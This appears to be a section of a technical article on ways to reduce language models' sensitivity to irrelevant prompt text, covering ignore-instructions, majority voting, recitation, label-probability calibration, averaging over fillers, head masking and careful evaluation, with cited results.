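Telling a model to ignore irrelevant material takes one sentence and almost no computation. In the best-known test, reported in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the final question of each of 100 school mathematics problems. A problem about fairground tickets, for example, gained a sentence about how far a neighbour rides to the bus station. The researchers varied the topic, names and numbers to produce 58,052 altered problems, and tested 4,000 of them. The prompt contained one solved example, but the irrelevant sentence came after it, inside the test question.

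The instruction, placed before the solved example, was "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that period, with step-by-step solutions were:

| Method | Accuracy on altered problems | Original problems solved in every altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.4% | 6% |
| Irrelevant sentence added to the solved example | 76.8% | 14% |
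| Instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
| Both of these changes | 78.1% | 17% |
| Plain prompt, majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1% | 30% |

The plain prompt scored 95% on the unaltered problems. Comparing against this score somewhat overstates the damage, because Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their methods had solved, and almost any change to a prompt will make the model fail some problems chosen this way. The comparison between remedies is more reliable because they were all tested on the same altered problems. The instruction recovered 5.4 points. On two sets of ordinary problems, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on one and raised it by 1.1 on the other.

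Adding more solved examples did not consistently improve accuracy. Using four examples instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but lowered it on altered problems that needed more than two steps, from 70.8% to 69.4% without the instruction and from 76.0% to 70.6% with it.

There is less evidence on current models, and it comes from a different task. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) gave models a word meaning that conflicted with what they already knew and asked them to translate. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to ignore the supplied meaning, the model still used it in 29% of trials without reasoning and in none with medium reasoning. By contrast, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on used the supplied meaning in 98.6% and 99.6% of all trials. A fifth of those trials included the instruction to ignore it, so both models must have disobeyed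 that instruction more than 90% of the time.

Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text seems most likely to fix errors in which it uses a stray fact or number as if it belonged to the task. The model can at least recognise and disregard text that has a meaning, whereas pseudo-words have no meaning to disregard, and their tokens stay in the prompt despite the instruction.

### Taking a majority vote

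In a majority vote, the model answers the same prompt several times with random sampling, and the most common answer is used. Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7. Voting raised accuracy on the unaltered problems by only one point, to 96%, but it raised accuracy on the altered problems much more, reducing the gap between the two from 22.6 points to 7.9. At least one of the 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so a better way of choosing among them could raise accuracy further.

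Voting works well on mathematics problems because wrong answers tend to scatter over many numbers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. The film-review prompt has only two labels, so every wrong answer is a vote for the same label. If leading text reduces the chance of the correct label from 90% to 60%, a vote over 21 independent answers returns the correct label 83% of the time. If the chance falls to 40%, the vote returns it only 17% of the time, which is worse than a single answer.

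Voting over several sampled answers removes random variation, but if the irrelevant text has raised the probability of a wrong answer above one half, voting makes that answer even more likely to be chosen. Generating 20 answers also takes about 20 times as much computation as generating one. Voting is pointless for a one-word label whose probability the experimenter can read, because a large vote would pick the most probable label. Letting the model reason before it answers also uses more computation, and it reduces the instability without removing it.

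### Reciting the relevant material

Recitation is useful when the model can identify the relevant text better than a fixed rule can. Du and colleagues used two steps:

1. Give the model the long prompt and ask it to copy out the material needed for the task.
2. Put only the copied material and the question in a new prompt, and ask for the answer there.

They tested this on school mathematics with Mistral-7B, placing essays between each problem's description and its final question:

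| Tokens of essays | Answering directly | Reciting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

At the longest setting, reciting raised the model's score by 31.2 points. It also raised the score by 5.6 points when there were no essays, so the remaining 25.6 points are a better estimate of how much of the essays' harm it reversed. Adding 26,250 tokens of essays lowered the score by 35.1 points when the model answered directly and by 9.5 points when it recited first.

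The gain could be smaller for leading text, because the new prompt in this experiment also brought the description and the question back together, and text at the start of a prompt never separates them. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained less when answering questions about long collections of documents. Its accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points on one set of questions and by 0 to 2.6 on another, across lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

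The method fails if the copy is incomplete. Du and colleagues left open models out of the document test because failures in recitation made them less accurate than when they answered directly. In the film-review prompt, the model would have to copy all four reviews with the right labels, and one swapped label would change the task. A practitioner could reduce this risk by asking the model for line numbers and having software copy the lines. The leading text might still affect which lines the model selects, but if it selects the right ones, the second prompt is the clean prompt, and the method repairs shifts of every kind. The method requires a second call to the model and, unless software does the copying, time for the model to write out the examples.

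### Calibrating the label probabilities

Calibration corrects the model's output and leaves the prompt alone. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed it because GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, came last, or were common in its training text. They used no irrelevant leading text, but the procedure carries over directly:

1. Keep the leading text and the examples, and replace the test question with an empty input such as "N/A".
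2. Record the probability of each label.
3. Run the real question and divide each label's probability by the one recorded for "N/A".
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.30 for the fifth review, and 0.75 and 0.25 for the placeholder input "N/A". Dividing gives 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93 and 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.20, which rescale to 0.44 and 0.56. The answer changes to "negative" because the model gave "positive" a slightly lower probability for the review than for the placeholder.

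With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on sorting news by topic, but only from 93.6% to 94.3% on film reviews, where there was little room to improve. A smaller version improved from 59.1% to 79.9% on the same reviews. The gain depends on the empty input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with the word "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A", and 79.0% with the average of "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. Zhao and colleagues adopted this average because it did best on the news task.

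The correction is the same for every question. Dividing by 0.75 and 0.25 subtracts ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.10, from the log-odds of "positive", so the answer is "positive" only if its original probability is above 75%. This works well if the leading text pushes all the reviews towards "positive" by a similar amount, as contextual entrainment from an essay full of the word "positive" might. The push then also appears in the "N/A" result, so the division cancels it.

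Suppose the leading text moves one review's log-odds for "positive" from +0.5 to −0.5 and another's from −0.5 to +0.5. No single correction added to every score can restore both answers, because restoring the first requires adding more than 0.5 and restoring the second requires subtracting more than 0.5.

A uniform shift towards one label can make some answers right and others wrong. For example, a shift towards "positive" helps a model classify positive reviews but makes it worse at negative ones. An experimenter therefore has to look at the labels as well as the scores. If nearly all the changed answers move towards one label, calibration is worth trying. It is much less useful for many of the changes that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang observed, such as arithmetic errors and misremembered facts, because there is no fixed set of labels to rebalance.

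Calibration also removes biases that were already present in the clean prompt. To correct only for the leading text, an experimenter can run "N/A" with and without it and multiply each label's probability by

p(label | examples, "N/A") / p(label | leading text, examples, "N/A")

If the clean "N/A" result is 0.60 and 0.40, the fifth review's probabilities become 0.70 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.56 and 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.25 = 0.48, which rescale to 0.54 and 0.46. The answer remains "positive", so in this case full calibration changed the answer because it also removed the bias from the examples.

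The empty input can be a poor substitute for a real review. Experimenters can instead average the label probabilities over a batch of real questions, but only if they know roughly how often each label should occur. Both methods require little computation, because one set of measurements can be reused for every question that shares the same leading text and examples. The main obstacle is that many commercial interfaces do not return label probabilities.

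### Averaging over several leading texts

If some leading text has to be present, the experimenter can run the question after K different texts and average the label probabilities:

p_avg(y) = [p(y | L₁, E, x) + … + p(y | L_K, E, x)] / K

Here y is a label, L₁ to L_K are the leading texts, E is the set of examples and x is the test question. Suppose that "positive" has a probability of 0.60 on the clean prompt and 0.35, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.42 after four strings of pseudo-words. The average, 0.43, depends less on the choice of string than any single result does, but the answer is still "negative", while the clean prompt gives "positive". More strings would make the average steadier but would not bring it back to 0.60, because averaging cancels only the differences between the strings' effects.

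Averaging over filler strings would not cancel the part of the effect that the strings share. The results of Zhang, Koyejo and Yang suggest that this part can be large, because Mistral-Large-3's worst-tail losses of about 50 points on three benchmarks were already averages over ten strings. Mixing pseudo-words with web pages and other fillers might cancel more, since different fillers affected partly different questions, but none of these experiments tested averaging as a remedy.

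Averaging over K different leading texts takes K runs per question. It is better suited to estimating how a model typically performs with irrelevant text in the prompt than to recovering a particular answer, because anyone who can replace the leading text can usually delete it.

### Changing the model

Developers with access to the model itself can also block some attention heads from reading the irrelevant context. In the four base models that Kukreja and colleagues tested, blocking about ten heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Developers first have to find those heads and mark which text to block.

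Further training is more expensive. Rodionov and colleagues trained a reasoning model on samples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, then tested it on mathematics problems with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of such text. After this training, the model reasoned for about as long with the irrelevant text as without it, but still scored lower. Shortened reasoning was therefore probably not the only reason the irrelevant text lowered its scores.

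### Checking a remedy on new questions

A remedy that does nothing can look effective when it is tested on the questions that seemed most affected. Sampling noise alone can make the worst-looking tenth of questions appear to lose about 27 points. That loss disappears when the questions are run again, so any remedy applied in between seems to have fixed it.

Trying many versions creates a similar error. If ten wordings of an instruction to ignore the text all have no effect, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 4 points, the best will appear to gain about 6 points on average.

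To avoid both errors, an experimenter can proceed as follows:

1. Randomly divide the questions into a development set and a test set, and do the same with the leading texts.
2. Use only the development set to choose the remedy and its settings, such as the wording of an instruction or the empty input for calibration.
3. Fix those choices and run the test set on four prompts: clean and with leading text, each with and without the remedy.
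4. Compare both treated prompts with the untreated clean prompt, question by question, using a separate noise floor for each comparison.

Running the clean prompt with the remedy shows whether the remedy changes answers that did not need fixing. To see whether the remedy helps the worst-affected questions, the experimenter can select them with the split-sample check and rerun them with the remedy. The affected questions differ between models, so the experimenter has to repeat the check for each new model.
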